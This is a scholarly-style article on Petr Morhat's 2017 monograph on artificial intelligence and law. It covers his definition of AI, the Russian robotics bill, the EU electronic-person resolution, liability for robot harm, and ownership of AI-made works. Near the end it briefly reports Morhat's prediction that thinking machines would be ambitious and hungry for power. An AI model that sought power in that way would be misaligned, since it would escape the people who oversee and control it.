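# Petr Morhat's 2017 monograph "Artificial Intelligence: A Legal View"

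## The book, its author and the legal ideas it uses

*Искусственный интеллект: правовой взгляд* ("Artificial Intelligence: A Legal View") is a 257-page monograph on artificial intelligence and law by Petr Morhat, a Russian judge and legal scholar whose name also appears in English as Morkhat. The Moscow publisher Buki Vedi published it in 2017 under the name of the Institute for State-Confessional Relations and Law ("state-confessional" refers to relations between the state and religious bodies). The publication details come from Valery Grebennikov's *Искусственный интеллект в правовом пространстве* (2018), a review of two of Morhat's later books. They match the details in the title of Alexander Evdokimov's review of the 2017 book, *A little bit about artificial intelligence* (2018). Grebennikov also says that nobody but Morhat had published books on the subject in Russia. He admires Morhat,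 but the claim would be easy to disprove with a single other book, and the other Russian legal writing known from 2017 consists of articles.

A search turned up neither the full text nor a table of contents, so any account of the book's contents must rely on works that cite it, chiefly *Правовые проблемы использования искусственного интеллекта*, a report from Kutafin Moscow State Law University by Alexey Minbaleev, Marina Dobrobaba and colleagues. The report refers to pages 39–40, 63–64 and 68 of the book. Morhat's own writings of 2018 are a guide to his later views. One of them, *Совершенствование российского законодательства в части регулирования правового положения юнитов искусственного интеллекта* (Morhat, 2018), lists the book in its references, but the link beside the entry seems, from its wording, to belong to an article on the "electronic person", a proposed legal status for some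 autonomous machines.

### Morhat and his teachers

In 2018 Morhat was a judge of the Arbitration Court of Moscow Region and taught at Kutafin University's institute for advanced training. He held a candidate of law degree, the first of Russia's two research degrees and roughly equivalent to a PhD. The second, doctor of law, requires another, more ambitious dissertation.

Morhat was a judge in the Arbitration Court of the Moscow Region. Russia's arbitration courts are state courts for commercial disputes, whereas "arbitration" in English usually means a private procedure in which the parties choose who settles their dispute. RUDN University's *Arbitration Court of the Moscow Region* says the court has two boards of judges, one for disputes arising from civil relations and one for administrative disputes. It is separate from the court for the city of Moscow, which *В фарватере электронного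 правосудия*, in the legal magazine Zakon, described as the largest economic court in Russia and in Europe, with more than 150 judges. Commercial judges regularly decide who is party to a contract, who owes money and whose property can be used to pay a debt. In his later books, Morhat asked much the same questions about AI.

Grebennikov calls Morhat and his academic adviser, Igor Ponkin, "fledglings" of the school of the late Gennady Maltsev, a professor of law and corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The department of the theory of state and law at the presidential academy in Moscow (RANEPA) is named after Maltsev. Natalia Frolova, a professor in that department, reviewed another of Morhat's books in *Bibliography in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Jurisprudence* (2018). Morhat's *On the Issue of the Legal Definition of the Term «Artificial Intelligence»* (2018)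 lists Maltsev's 800-page treatise on the social foundations of law among its references, though this is weak evidence of how Maltsev influenced him.

Ponkin's influence is easier to see. He trained first as a military nuclear physicist and later wrote about AI, notably with Alena Redkina in *Artificial Intelligence from the Point of View of Law* (2018). Minbaleev and colleagues find Ponkin and Redkina's definition of AI close to Morhat's. Both definitions also use the vocabulary of cybernetics, which is rare among civil lawyers and may well come from Ponkin.

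### Who can hold rights

Much of the argument about AI and law depends on the distinction between subjects and objects of law. A subject of law holds rights and owes duties. It can own a warehouse, lease it out and sue a tenant who does not pay, and a court can order it to pay others. An object of law is what those rights and duties concern, such as the warehouse, a car or a computer program. Legal personality is the capacity to be a subject. Human beings have it, but a car does not, however well it drives. When a self-driving car injures somebody, any liability therefore falls on a person, such as the owner, the user or the manufacturer.

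Companies also have legal personality, though they are not human. The reasons are practical and do not require anyone to believe that a company thinks or feels. Suppose forty people put money into a shipping line. If the law recognized only the investors, all forty would have to sign every contract, each death among them would disrupt the ownership of the ships, and a creditor could claim any investor's house. So the law treats the line as another person. The company owns the ships, signs contracts in its own name and pays its debts from its own property, while the investors normally risk only what they put in.

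This is why arguments about the legal status of machines so often use the company as an example. The lawyers Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov (2017), in *Искусственный интеллект и автономные устройства в контексте права*, drew on the fiction theory, which holds that a legal entity is "created by the legal order". On this view, legislators could choose to make a robot a legal person, as they did with the company.

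The fiction theory removes the objection that only humans can be persons in law, so machines could be given legal personality, but it leaves open whether anyone would gain from this. A company's directors take its decisions, its investors supply its property, and people bear the loss when a court orders it to pay. A robot has no property until somebody gives it some, and no stake in keeping it. Whether legal personality for machines makes sense therefore depends on who funds the machine, who controls it, and who pays when its money runs out. Russian lawyers are still arguing about the question. Gennady Uvarkin (2026), in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта*, sets out to explain why the law will not recognise AI systems as subjects.

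### Russian law and debate in 2017

Russia had few legal rules on AI or robots when Morhat's book came out. Arkhipov and Naumov found no special regulation of robotics, only narrow measures such as amendments to the Air Code on drones and a technical standard, in force since January 2016, that set the terminology for robots. They placed AI and autonomous devices in a "grey zone" of existing law, both in Russia and abroad. Minbaleev and colleagues date Russia's first official definition of AI to the national AI strategy that the president approved in October 2019, two years after the book.

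The government had meanwhile begun to treat AI as an economic priority. Morhat lists a strategy for scientific and technological development from December 2016, one for the information society from May 2017, and the "Digital Economy" programme from July 2017. He reads them as commitments to develop AI and bring it into use, but such commitments do not establish who is liable for an accident.

The most detailed legal proposal of the time was a robotics bill that the law firm Dentons drafted in December 2016 for the company Grishin Robotics. Its authors, Arkhipov and Naumov, later published the full text. The bill would have amended the Civil Code and created two categories. A "robot" was a device able to act, determine its actions and assess their consequences without full human control. A "robot-agent" was a robot whose owner had decided to let it take part in commerce and whose design suited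 it for that. The robot-agent would have separate property, use that property to meet its debts, and acquire rights and duties in its own name. Russian civil law describes a company in much the same terms, a parallel that Arkhipov and Naumov drew themselves.

A robot would become an agent, regardless of its intelligence, only after its manufacturer had voluntarily entered the model in a state register and its owner had then publicly announced that it was starting work as an agent. Until then, the law would treat whatever the robot did as the act of the person in possession of it.

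If a delivery robot buys packaging from a supplier and later knocks down a cyclist, ordinary rules treat it as an object in both cases and hold the people behind it liable. Under the bill, the robot is a subject in the purchase if it is a registered agent and buys the packaging in its own name. The debt then falls on the robot's own property, and the owner risks only the property handed over to it, much as a shareholder does. In the collision, the same robot is an object. The bill classed a robot as a source of increased danger, an existing category in Russian law, if the lack of full human control made harm more likely. Whoever possessed the robot would then have to compensate the cyclist, unless the possessor could prove that the fault lay with the developer, the manufacturer or the maintenance firm. Those parties would be liable even without fault on their part.

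The bill treated the machine as both a legal subject and an object. It gave the machine legal personality for contracts but not where the machine causes physical danger, with a narrow exception for robot-agents that possess other robot-agents. This is more cautious than the phrase "rights for robots" suggests, and the other clauses are cautious too. A government body would decide which kinds of business robot-agents could enter. Only their owners could represent them in court. Every robot-agent also needed an emergency function that let the other party report a legal conflict the machine could not resolve, and dealings would then stop until a human or company owner stepped in.

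The bill covered devices and expressly excluded programs that were not part of one. It would not have applied to a system on a server that drafted contracts or set prices, however autonomous. But the definition that Minbaleev and colleagues quote from Morhat's book includes purely virtual systems as well as cyber-physical ones, in which software controls physical equipment.

Arkhipov and Naumov offered their text as a starting point for discussion and did not expect parliament to pass it unchanged. They granted that the legal personality of robots was perhaps not yet a pressing practical matter. Their larger plan had four steps: a state policy on robotics, a framework law, changes to the codes and to the laws on particular industries, and finally detailed regulations from individual ministries.

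Outside the law firms, the debate took place largely in the press. *Legal personality of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by the student author Feodor Uzhov, cites four news reports on the legal status of robots and AI. One, from June 2016, told Russian readers that "electronic persons" might appear in Europe. Another, from 13 February 2017, announced that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, would legalise relations between robots and people. It appeared three days before the European Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules on robotics. A third reported that the Duma's speaker had called for AI to be legalised.

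Uzhov claims that there was no earlier scholarly work to build on, which is an understandable exaggeration. Arkhipov and Naumov cite a 2016 article by E. N. Iriskina and K. O. Belyakov on liability for harm done by a robot as a "quasi-subject" of civil law. In his article on the definition of AI, Morhat cites two more pieces from 2017, one by O. A. Yastrebov on the case for giving robots the status of electronic persons and one by V. N. Sinelnikova and O. V. Revinsky on rights in what AI produces. *Искусственный интеллект в правовом пространстве* (2018), an article from RUDN University that shares its title with Grebennikov's review, named the study of the electronic person as one possible direction for Russian law.

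In November 2018 Morhat called the existing legal interpretations of AI contradictory, fragmentary and superficial, and thought Russian work on the key points especially weak. In his view, lawyers had no shared understanding of what AI is, who should answer for its actions or who owns the works it creates. There is reason to discount his judgment somewhat, since Russian academics routinely open their articles by declaring a gap that they then fill, and he had by then published several books of his own on the subject. But the record supports him on how little had been written, since it contains only a handful of articles and one draft bill.

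### The works that followed

Four more publications appeared in 2018, all from the Moscow publisher Unity-Dana. The title of the first one listed below uses Morhat's term "unit" (юнит), which in his November 2018 article means any system, object, device or agent that carries artificial intelligence. The four came out close together, because Grebennikov's review, which gives details of them all but not the order in which they appeared, had reached the journal by 19 June.

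- *Правосубъектность юнитов искусственного интеллекта* ("The Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence Units"), a monograph of 113 pages, weighs the possible forms of legal personality for AI, their limits and consequences, and liability for what a unit does or fails to do.
- *Право интеллектуальной собственности и искусственный интеллект* ("Intellectual Property Law and Artificial Intelligence"), a monograph of 121 pages, carries the inquiry into intellectual property.
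- *Искусственный интеллект. Право. Технологии. Экономика. Управление* ("Artificial Intelligence. Law. Technology. Economy. Management"), a bibliographic index of 131 pages, sorts Russian and foreign writing into 31 sections, which Frolova lists in full: they run from the concept of AI to blockchain, by way of AI judges, weapons and sport.
- A syllabus of 123 pages for a course called "Artificial Intelligence and Law" turned the subject into something a law faculty could teach at master's level.

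The two monographs total 234 pages, fewer than the 2017 book alone. Each has three chapters, and the first monograph has 200 footnotes and the second 177. Morhat had moved from a general view of the field to two civil law problems within it.

His articles took the work further. His November 2018 article contains draft amendments to the Civil Code on who owns works made with or by AI. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Proceedings* (Morkhat, 2019) examines AI in his own profession, both as a judge's assistant and as an electronic judge.

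The exact title and date of Morhat's doctoral dissertation are unconfirmed. Grebennikov describes Ponkin as Morhat's научный консультант, the Russian title for an adviser on a doctoral rather than a candidate's dissertation, so Morhat was probably working on it by the middle of 2018. The byline of the 2019 article still gives his degree as candidate of law, but bylines are not always updated promptly after a new degree.

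## How the book defines artificial intelligence

How a law defines artificial intelligence determines who must obey the law and who can benefit from it. In 2021 the Russian government set rules for subsidising pilot projects in AI, and the economics ministry issued criteria for deciding which projects counted as AI. Software that did not meet the criteria could not receive the subsidy. Nikolay Arkhiereev (2025) mentions these rules in *Artificial Intelligence: Its Concept and Characteristics* and reports that the number of Russian official documents using the term "artificial intelligence" rose from about 80 in September 2019 to more than 1,200 in May 2025.

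Anton Vasilev, Olga Vasileva and Dariusz Szpoper (2018), in *"Smart Machines" – a Challenge for Ethics and Jurisprudence*, put the lack of a definition first on their list of legal problems with AI. In their view, AI is hard to define because scholars have no agreed definition of human intelligence to build on, and because specialists use "artificial intelligence" alongside overlapping terms such as machine learning and neural networks.

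### The wording of 2017 and the wordings of 2018

The only trace of Morhat's survey of other people's definitions is in Vasilev and colleagues, who cite page 69 for the distinction between weak AI, which handles particular tasks such as writing film scripts, and strong AI, which handles a wide range of tasks. The distinction is too common to be much evidence of whom Morhat had read.

Morhat's own definition seems to be on the same page. Laptev (2019), in *Понятие искусственного интеллекта и юридическая ответственность за его работу*, cites page 69 of the 2017 book for a short version. It describes AI as a wholly or partly autonomous, self-organising system of computer hardware and software, virtual or cyber-physical, that can think, organise itself, learn, take its own decisions "etc." Vasilev and colleagues give a much longer version, which lists seven groups of abilities where Laptev has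 "etc." They cite no page for it, but it very probably comes from the book too, because its opening matches Laptev's almost word for word and the book is the only work by Morhat in their footnotes.

The word "unit" is less certain, because it appears in brackets after "system" in the long version but is missing from the short one. Laptev was abridging, so he may have cut it. If he did, Morhat was using the term a year before he put it in a title.

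Alexey Minbaleev (2022), in *The Concept of "Artificial Intelligence" in Law*, cites the same pages of the book as the Kutafin University report, but his bibliography lists the book at 420 pages instead of 257. Morhat's 2018 doctoral dissertation, on the legal personality of AI in intellectual property law, is 420 pages long. The cited page numbers probably still refer to the book, because the last of them, page 68, is next to the page that Laptev cites, while the definitions that later writers quote from the dissertation are on pages 30–31 and 41.

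The dissertation contains at least two wordings of the definition. The one on pages 30–31, which Arkhiereev quotes with many cuts, is close to the long version of 2017. The one on page 41 is new, and Oxana Dyakonova (2024) quotes it in full in *On the Question of the Concept of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. It defines AI as an autonomous complex of software, or of software and hardware, with an interface for human users. If the AI is cyber-physical, it also has sensors and actuators, the parts that act on the physical world. Morhat now describes its human-like abilities as emulated by mathematical and technical means. He kept learning, self-organisation and self-testing but dropped several of the stranger items from the earlier list. This second definition is the better of the two and appears to date from 2018.

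### The elements

Morhat defines AI as a system or unit, while other writers define it as a branch of science or a set of techniques. A branch of science can't be registered or sued, but a unit can be counted, sold and perhaps one day treated as a person in law, which may be why the word appealed to him. The definition doesn't make clear where one unit ends and the next begins. If a manufacturer installs the same program in ten thousand cars and updates them all overnight, the 2017 wording gives no reason to count ten thousand units instead of one. In that definition AI is the unit, but in Morhat's November 2018 article the unit only carries the AI. The later usage makes each car a unit, which a court could at least work with.

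The unit may be virtual or cyber-physical, and cyber-physical units include "bio-cybernetic" systems, which presumably join electronics to living tissue. Laptev's example of AI without a body is IBM Watson, a program that businesses use. But he calls even purely digital AI a "cyber-physical system", so Russian lawyers were not all using that term in the same way. Morhat may have met the term in a 2016 European Parliament study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, which his 2018 article on the definition cites.

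"Fully or partly autonomous" excludes very little, since even a thermostat is partly autonomous. "Self-organising" is a term from cybernetics for a system that changes its own structure without outside instructions. This requirement would exclude many systems if there were a known way for a court to test for it.

Then come the abilities, in seven groups:

- human-like thinking, including the recognition of images, symbols and languages, reasoning, modelling, reflection, figurative thought and evaluation;
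- self-reference, self-regulation, self-limitation and adaptation to changing conditions;
- keeping itself in homeostasis, the stable internal state that a living body maintains;
- genetic search, a technique that breeds new solutions from the better earlier ones, and the accumulation of information and experience;
- learning, including from its own mistakes, and the independent development and use of algorithms for "self-homologation";
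- devising tests for itself, and testing itself, computer reality and, where possible, physical reality;
- human-like independent decisions and problem-solving, creative work included.

Homologation is the official approval of a product, such as a new car model, as meeting required standards. Self-homologation would then mean that a system checks whether it meets the standards itself, but this is a guess.

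A bigger difficulty is that the definition leaves unclear whether a system needs all seven groups of abilities or only some, because the list has no "and" or "or" between its items. Its grammar suggests that all seven are needed, but then almost nothing would qualify, because most AI systems do not use genetic search. If one ability were enough, only the vague requirement of self-organisation would exclude central heating, which regulates itself.

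### Ponkin and Redkina's definition

Ponkin and Redkina also define AI as a system of computers, software and hardware, which may be electronic (including virtual), electro-mechanical, bio-electro-mechanical or hybrid. Under their definition, the system has a "cognitive-functional architecture" and enough computing power, either its own or borrowed. It is autonomous, perceives and models its surroundings, makes and carries out decisions, understands its own behaviour, learns, and performs functions usually reserved for humans, including some creative ones. It can also homologate itself and its subsystems, including by developing common "languages" for communicating with other AIs.

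Morhat's definition and Ponkin and Redkina's almost certainly have a common origin. Both use the word "homologation", which two sets of lawyers are very unlikely to have chosen independently, and both include self-reference and biological hybrids. Autonomy and learning also appear in both, but this is weak evidence because most definitions of AI include them. Only Morhat's definition includes homeostasis, genetic search and the tests, and only Ponkin and Redkina's specifies architecture and computing power.

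Morhat's book was published in 2017, before Ponkin and Redkina's article, which its journal received on 14 April 2018. Morhat therefore could not have copied the shared phrases from the published article, but the dates don't establish who thought of them. Ponkin and Redkina consulted most of their online sources in December 2017, and their reference list does not include Morhat. But Ponkin was Morhat's adviser, and the two could have exchanged drafts or talked. Morhat's 2018 article cites another piece by Ponkin and Redkina, on AI and intellectual property, so he was reading their work by then.

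Later writers tend to get the order of the definitions wrong. Evgeniy Kovanov (2024), in *The Norm-Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, says Ponkin and Redkina were the first Russian legal scholars to attempt a comprehensive definition, and treats Morhat's as related to theirs. He cites Morhat only from the 2018 abstract of the dissertation, which would explain the mistake.

Minbaleev misquotes the definition as giving AI *правосубъектность*, which means legal personality. Arkhiereev and Vasilev and colleagues quote it as giving AI a certain *субъектность*, roughly the quality of being an agent. The difference matters because a definition that included legal personality would settle, by wording alone, the question these lawyers were arguing about.

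### Three cases

Morhat's definition excludes a tax calculator that applies fixed rates and deductions to the figures a user enters. The calculator is virtual, and it is partly autonomous in the weak sense that nobody does the sums by hand, but it does not learn, reorganise itself or choose between courses of action. Its inability to learn is the clearest reason for excluding it. Arkhiereev likewise excludes a pocket calculator, because memory, its own power supply and the ability to compute do not amount to a set of human cognitive functions. He notes that the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also leaves out systems that only carry out operations automatically under predefined rules.

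A self-driving car is cyber-physical, recognises what its cameras pick up, adapts to traffic and decides when to brake, but it may not meet the definition's learning requirement. A manufacturer may train the driving software beforehand and then leave it unchanged on the road until the next update. Arkhiereev reports a classification by the computer scientist Arend Hintze in which such cars track the speed and direction of nearby vehicles but do not store these observations as experience. The result therefore depends on whether the unit is the car alone, which may not learn, or also includes the manufacturer's computers, where the training takes place. Morhat left this boundary open, so a manufacturer's lawyer could dispute it.

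An AI agent of 2026 is usually a program built on a large language model. A user gives it a goal, and it works through many steps on its own, such as searching the web, writing and running code, sending messages or making purchases. It fits parts of the 2017 text very well, because it handles languages, reasons, solves problems independently and can write tests for its own code. Learning is a problem, as it was with the car, because the model's parameters commonly stay fixed during use and the agent relies on stored notes. It is even harder to decide what counts as one agent, because thousands of copies of a model may be running at once and a single task may involve several of them. The unit could be the model, one running copy or the whole group working for one user.

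In all three cases, the result depends mostly on whether the system makes decisions independently and learns. The requirement that it be virtual or cyber-physical excludes nothing. A court could not measure homeostasis, reflection, figurative thought or self-homologation. For example, an engineer could argue that a car maintains homeostasis by cooling its battery, and nobody could disprove this.

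### Objections

Grebennikov thought the definition more developed and fundamental than anyone else's. His one criticism was that Morhat did not stress that AI is biologically non-living matter. Morhat had included bio-cybernetic systems and borrowed homeostasis from physiology, so a reader could fairly ask whether a device containing cultured nerve cells would count.

The point does appear in Morhat's 2018 dissertation, according to Kovanov, who found a remark in its abstract that AI is separate from biological life. Morhat may have been answering Grebennikov, whose review reached its journal in June 2018, though no source reports this. He could just as easily have taken the idea from the European Parliament's 2017 resolution, whose criteria for a smart robot include the absence of life. Kovanov counts the addition among the truisms that a definition can do without.

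Kovanov's more serious objection is that not every AI system can have abilities such as reflection, autonomous homeostasis and theorem proving all at once. He also complains that Morhat mixes what existing systems do with what future ones might do. Both complaints are fair if the definition requires a system to have every ability on the list. Kovanov still ranks it above Ponkin and Redkina's definition because it focuses on abilities, while theirs focuses on technical components. He instead defines AI as a "complex technology" capable of autonomous human-like activity directed at specific tasks. This definition is shorter, but a judge would still have to decide what "human-like" means.

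Dyakonova objects that people who have to apply the law will struggle with a definition that contains so many non-legal words, though she grants that Morhat explains terms such as "unit" and "actuator" in the dissertation. Arkhiereev finds both Morhat's definition and Ponkin and Redkina's thorough but hard to understand and use. His opinion carries some weight because he presides over the commercial court of Bashkortostan and would have to use such definitions.

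Minbaleev does not criticize Morhat directly, noting only that Morhat's position resembles Ponkin and Redkina's, but one of his general points applies to Morhat's definition. Minbaleev wants lawyers to distinguish AI, which he regards as a set of technologies, from an AI system, which is where those technologies operate. Morhat's definition merges the two. Minbaleev would put a short general definition in a federal law and leave the features of particular systems to technical standards and lower-level regulations. That would keep most of Morhat's seven groups out of the statute, which would probably be an improvement.

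Kovanov, Dyakonova and Arkhiereev all worked from the dissertation or its abstract, so their criticism applies to the 2017 book only where the wording is the same.

### The official Russian definition

Technical standards defined AI long before the national strategy of October 2019 did. A 1990 Soviet standard, which Kovanov describes as still valid, defines AI as a computer's ability to model thinking by performing functions that people usually associate with human intelligence. Laptev quotes a 2009 standard that defines AI as the artificially reproduced activity of human thought. Morhat therefore had official definitions to start from in 2017, but none covered rights or liability.

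The 2019 strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. On specific tasks, its results must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set includes infrastructure, software, and processes and services for handling data. An April 2020 federal law that set up an experimental legal regime for AI in Moscow uses nearly the same definition.

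Like Morhat, the drafters measured AI against human beings, but nothing distinctive in their wording comes from him. They defined AI by imitation and results, whereas Morhat defined it by faculties inside the machine. A "complex of technological solutions" is also an unlikely candidate for legal personality, unlike a unit, which is an obvious one.

Minbaleev repeats two objections to the official text, that likeness to human cognition is a doubtful basis for a definition and that nobody has established what features human intellectual results have. Dyakonova also points out that no Russian statute explains what imitating cognitive functions means.

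The president amended the strategy in February 2024. The new wording, which Arkhiereev quotes, drops self-learning from the definition, and the results may now match or surpass human ones. The self-driving car and the AI agent now fit the definition more clearly, since a system can qualify even if its parameters stay fixed during use. The tax calculator still doesn't qualify, because it follows a preset algorithm. The amended strategy also defines strong AI as a type that can perform various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human help.

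A strategy is a policy document, however, and Arkhiereev argued in 2025 that Russia still had no definition of AI as an object of law, despite the Moscow statute. Several groups were then drafting a law on AI, and the government was preparing a new policy paper on its regulation. His article describes the situation in August 2025, and any law passed since could have changed it.

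## The legal problems, the foreign models and the book's conclusions

All known page citations of Morhat's 2017 book concern what AI is. For example, Sergey Nikitenko's 2020 survey of theories about the legal status of AI, *The Concepts of Artificial Intelligence Legal Personality*, cites page 69 for the features of AI and relies on other authors for rights and liability. The answers below on harm, ownership and legal personality therefore come from Morhat's 2018 writings, though he may well have held the same views in 2017. In his November 2018 article, Morhat says that his earlier works had touched on autonomous weapons and smart contracts. The 2017 book, as a general survey of AI and law, is a likely place for both, but this is a guess.

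### Harm, ownership and other problems

In *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?* (2018), Gadis Gadzhiev, a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court, and Elena Voinikanis discuss the case of a self-learning drone that injures a passer-by. The manufacturer is liable if the software was defective, and the owner is liable for training the drone badly. But nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so the victim may be unable to trace the injury to anything either of them did. The law could make one of them pay regardless of fault, require insurance, or make the machine itself liable. Morhat's first 2018 monograph deals with liability, but the writers who cite him do not report which rule he preferred.

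Morhat was cautious about legal personality for AI. In November 2018 he wrote that Russia needed no legislation on the personality of AI units for at least two or three years. Elsewhere that year he called their personality "multimodal", apparently meaning that different situations could call for different kinds of status. He also saw no pressing need to let AI hold copyrights or patents.

Morhat was much more definite about who should own what AI produces. He drafted two new clauses for Article 1228 of the Civil Code, which deals with authorship of intellectual works. Under the first, a person who makes a substantial creative contribution and uses AI only for help owns the result. The second gives the rights to works that AI creates autonomously to the system's manufacturer, or to the licensee if the manufacturer has licensed the system. So if a café licenses a music program that composes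 a jingle by itself, the café owns the jingle.

Open licences were a special case, in which the rights would go to the person whose creative contribution was essential as the basis for the work. If there was no such person, the work would enter the public domain. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the clause, which applies only where no human made a substantial creative contribution. Morhat perhaps had in mind someone whose earlier work the system built on, but he doesn't say so in the draft.

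The proposal would have changed Russian law considerably. In *Artificial Intelligence: The First Steps to Subjectivity in Law* (2022), Dmitry Chernousov, a Moscow magistrate, found no basis in Russian law for protecting a work whose author or co-author is a machine. He also describes a November 2019 case in which a court in Shenzhen, China, protected a report written by Tencent's Dreamwriter program because the developers had chosen its data, template and style. That reasoning fits the first clause of Morhat's proposal, but the second would protect a work even if nobody had made such choices.

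Morhat wanted legislation without delay on two subjects, smart contracts (programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically) and the military use of autonomous weapons, but he left both out of his own proposals. In March 2019 parliament partly addressed smart contracts by amending the Civil Code to let parties agree that software will perform their obligations automatically. Morhat's November article contains no rule for weapons, so it is unclear whether he would have held the commander, the manufacturer or the state responsible.

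Morhat discussed courts in his 2019 article, but he has no known answer for medicine. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis consider a diagnostic robot that makes a mistake, and list the existing rules that might apply: joint liability, liability for a source of increased danger, and a manufacturer's liability to consumers.

### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules on robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The resolution was a request to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and did not change any liability rules.

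Paragraph 1 contains a request to the Commission for common definitions and suggests criteria for a "smart" robot. Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses those data. It has at least a minor physical support, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings and is not biologically alive. The ability to learn from experience is an optional criterion. Paragraph 2 proposes an EU register of advanced robots, but only for categories where registration is "relevant and necessary".

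Parliament asked the Commission to choose between two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot. Under risk management, the person best able to reduce the risk pays. Parliament thought that in either case, for the time being, a human and not a robot must be responsible.

Paragraph 59 lists solutions for the Commission to study when assessing the impact of a future law. One is compulsory insurance, which producers or owners of certain robots would take out much as car owners do. Another is a compensation fund, which would cover uninsured damage, among other things. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might have limited liability in return. An individual registration number would link each robot to its fund.

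The last solution, in paragraph 59(f), is the electronic person, a possible status "in the long run" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. It might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently. Mady Delvaux, who steered the text through Parliament, said in the debate on 15 February that it asked the Commission to examine the consequences of all these solutions. Press reports that Europe was about to give robots rights therefore went well beyond the text.

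### What Morhat took from abroad, and what he concluded

The 2017 definition of AI shows little sign of the resolution's influence, since it covers purely virtual systems and counts learning among AI's abilities. The only close match in wording, "not living in the biological sense", appears in Morhat's later definition, from November 2018.

European influence is clearer in Morhat's later work on the electronic person. In *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law* (2025), Alexander Rybin attributes Morhat's use of the term in a 2019 article partly to European regulation. When he wrote about ownership in 2018, Morhat drew on American debates. He considered a model by Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong Liu that divides the rights in an AI's invention among programmers, data suppliers, owners, investors and several others. He rejected it because most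 of them contribute too little and each would earn almost nothing. He also mentioned new policy documents in China and Japan, but only as evidence that other countries were taking action.

Only descriptive material can be attributed to the 2017 book itself: a definition of AI and the distinction between its weak and strong forms. The book may have ended with proposals for legislation, but nobody quotes any. The recommendations date from 2018 and consist of the two clauses on ownership, a statutory definition of AI, and urgent work on weapons and smart contracts. These proposals are modest, although Morhat predicted in the same November article that thinking machines would be ambitious and hungry for power. He also advised waiting on legal personality, but only for a limited period, which ended in 2021 at the latest.

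### A delivery robot causes 3 million roubles of harm

Suppose a courier company's robot swerves on a pavement and knocks over a pedestrian, whose medical costs and lost earnings come to 3 million roubles. The robot learned to swerve from experience, and nobody can say exactly why it swerved this time.

Under the Russian Civil Code the robot is a thing, so it cannot be liable. The pedestrian's best claim is under Article 1079, which makes the possessor of a source of increased danger liable without fault. The company would have to pay the full 3 million unless it proved force majeure or the pedestrian's intent. A court could reduce the sum if the pedestrian was grossly negligent. If the manufacturer was to blame, the company could then try to recover the money from it.

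The Code doesn't mention delivery robots. Courts can add to its list of dangerous activities, and they would probably include a heavy machine that nobody fully controls, but they might not include a slow one the size of a suitcase. If they didn't, the ordinary rule in Article 1064 would apply, and the company could avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. The pedestrian would then have to sue the manufacturer and show that something it did caused the accident. The Code's strict rules on defective goods wouldn't help, because they cover only goods bought for consumer purposes.

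If the robot is instead an electronic person with a fund of 1 million roubles and is the only one liable, the pedestrian receives 1 million and bears the other 2 million. A legislator could avoid this by making the owner pay the rest. *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm* (2025) proposes subsidiary liability of this general kind for harm from AI, under which a second person pays when the first does not.

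| Rule | Fund pays | Company pays | Pedestrian bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, source of increased danger | – | 3 million | 0 |
| Civil Code, company proves it was not at fault | – | 0 | 3 million, unless the manufacturer is liable |
| Electronic person, solely liable | 1 million | 0 | 2 million |
| Electronic person, owner liable for the rest | 1 million | 2 million | 0 |

Electronic personhood is worse for the pedestrian than strict liability but better than a failed claim based on fault. It would also help the pedestrian in cases where the company has no money. A Russian limited liability company needs only 10,000 roubles of charter capital, so a right to 3 million from such a company could be worth less than a guaranteed million. But the protection then comes from the money set aside, and the law could require the company to set money aside or insure itself without making the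 robot a person.

A fixed fund is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 resolution. Under paragraph 52, except in cases of damage to property, a future law should not restrict the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. A fixed fund does this to the pedestrian, who is compensated for only a third of the loss because a robot was responsible.

### The argument over electronic persons

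Gadzhiev and Voinikanis are more open to legal personality for robots than most Russian writers. They point out that the Latin *persona* originally meant a theatrical mask, and that Roman lawyers distinguished the legal mask from the human being who wore it. Later courts have recognised ships, Hindu idols and, in India in 2000, the Sikh scripture as legal persons. Russian law recognises Cossack societies as legal entities. If a practical need arises, Gadzhiev and Voinikanis would consider making robots a special kind of legal entity or "quasi-subjects", which the law would treat like subjects for some purposes.

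These examples show that the law can grant personality to a non-human. They are less useful for deciding whether it should, because an idol has property and a human manager who goes to court on its behalf. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis accept that the case for personality becomes doubtful if the robot cannot pay, and suggest that it could accumulate money in various ways, including insurance. But an insurer can pay the pedestrian just as well if the company holds the policy. They also cite Samir Chopra and Laurence White's argument that holding artificial agents liable would make legal discourse about them more coherent, which may be true but would do little for an injured person.

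Gadzhiev and Voinikanis have stronger answers to the European critics. A 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee warned that electronic personality could lead to robots having a right to life, dignity or even a pension, and would blur the line between humans and machines. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis reply that a robot could be a subject for one purpose and in certain legal relations only. This is already possible for companies, which own property but have no right to a pension. In the debate, the French MEP Gilles Lebreton made the more practical objection that personality would relieve manufacturers and users of responsibility. The delivery robot example supports his objection in cases where only the robot is liable.

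Rybin thinks that AI fits none of the models of personality in Russian law and proposes a quasi-subject modelled on the Roman slave. A slave was property but could manage a *peculium*, a fund that the master set aside, and make deals with it. Creditors could sue the master, normally only up to the value of the fund. A robot with 1 million roubles looks very similar, but the Roman limit applied to contracts. When a slave injured somebody or damaged property, Roman law generally made the master pay the damages or hand over the slave. The analogy therefore suits a robot's contracts, such as buying packaging, better than the harm it causes, such as knocking down a pedestrian.

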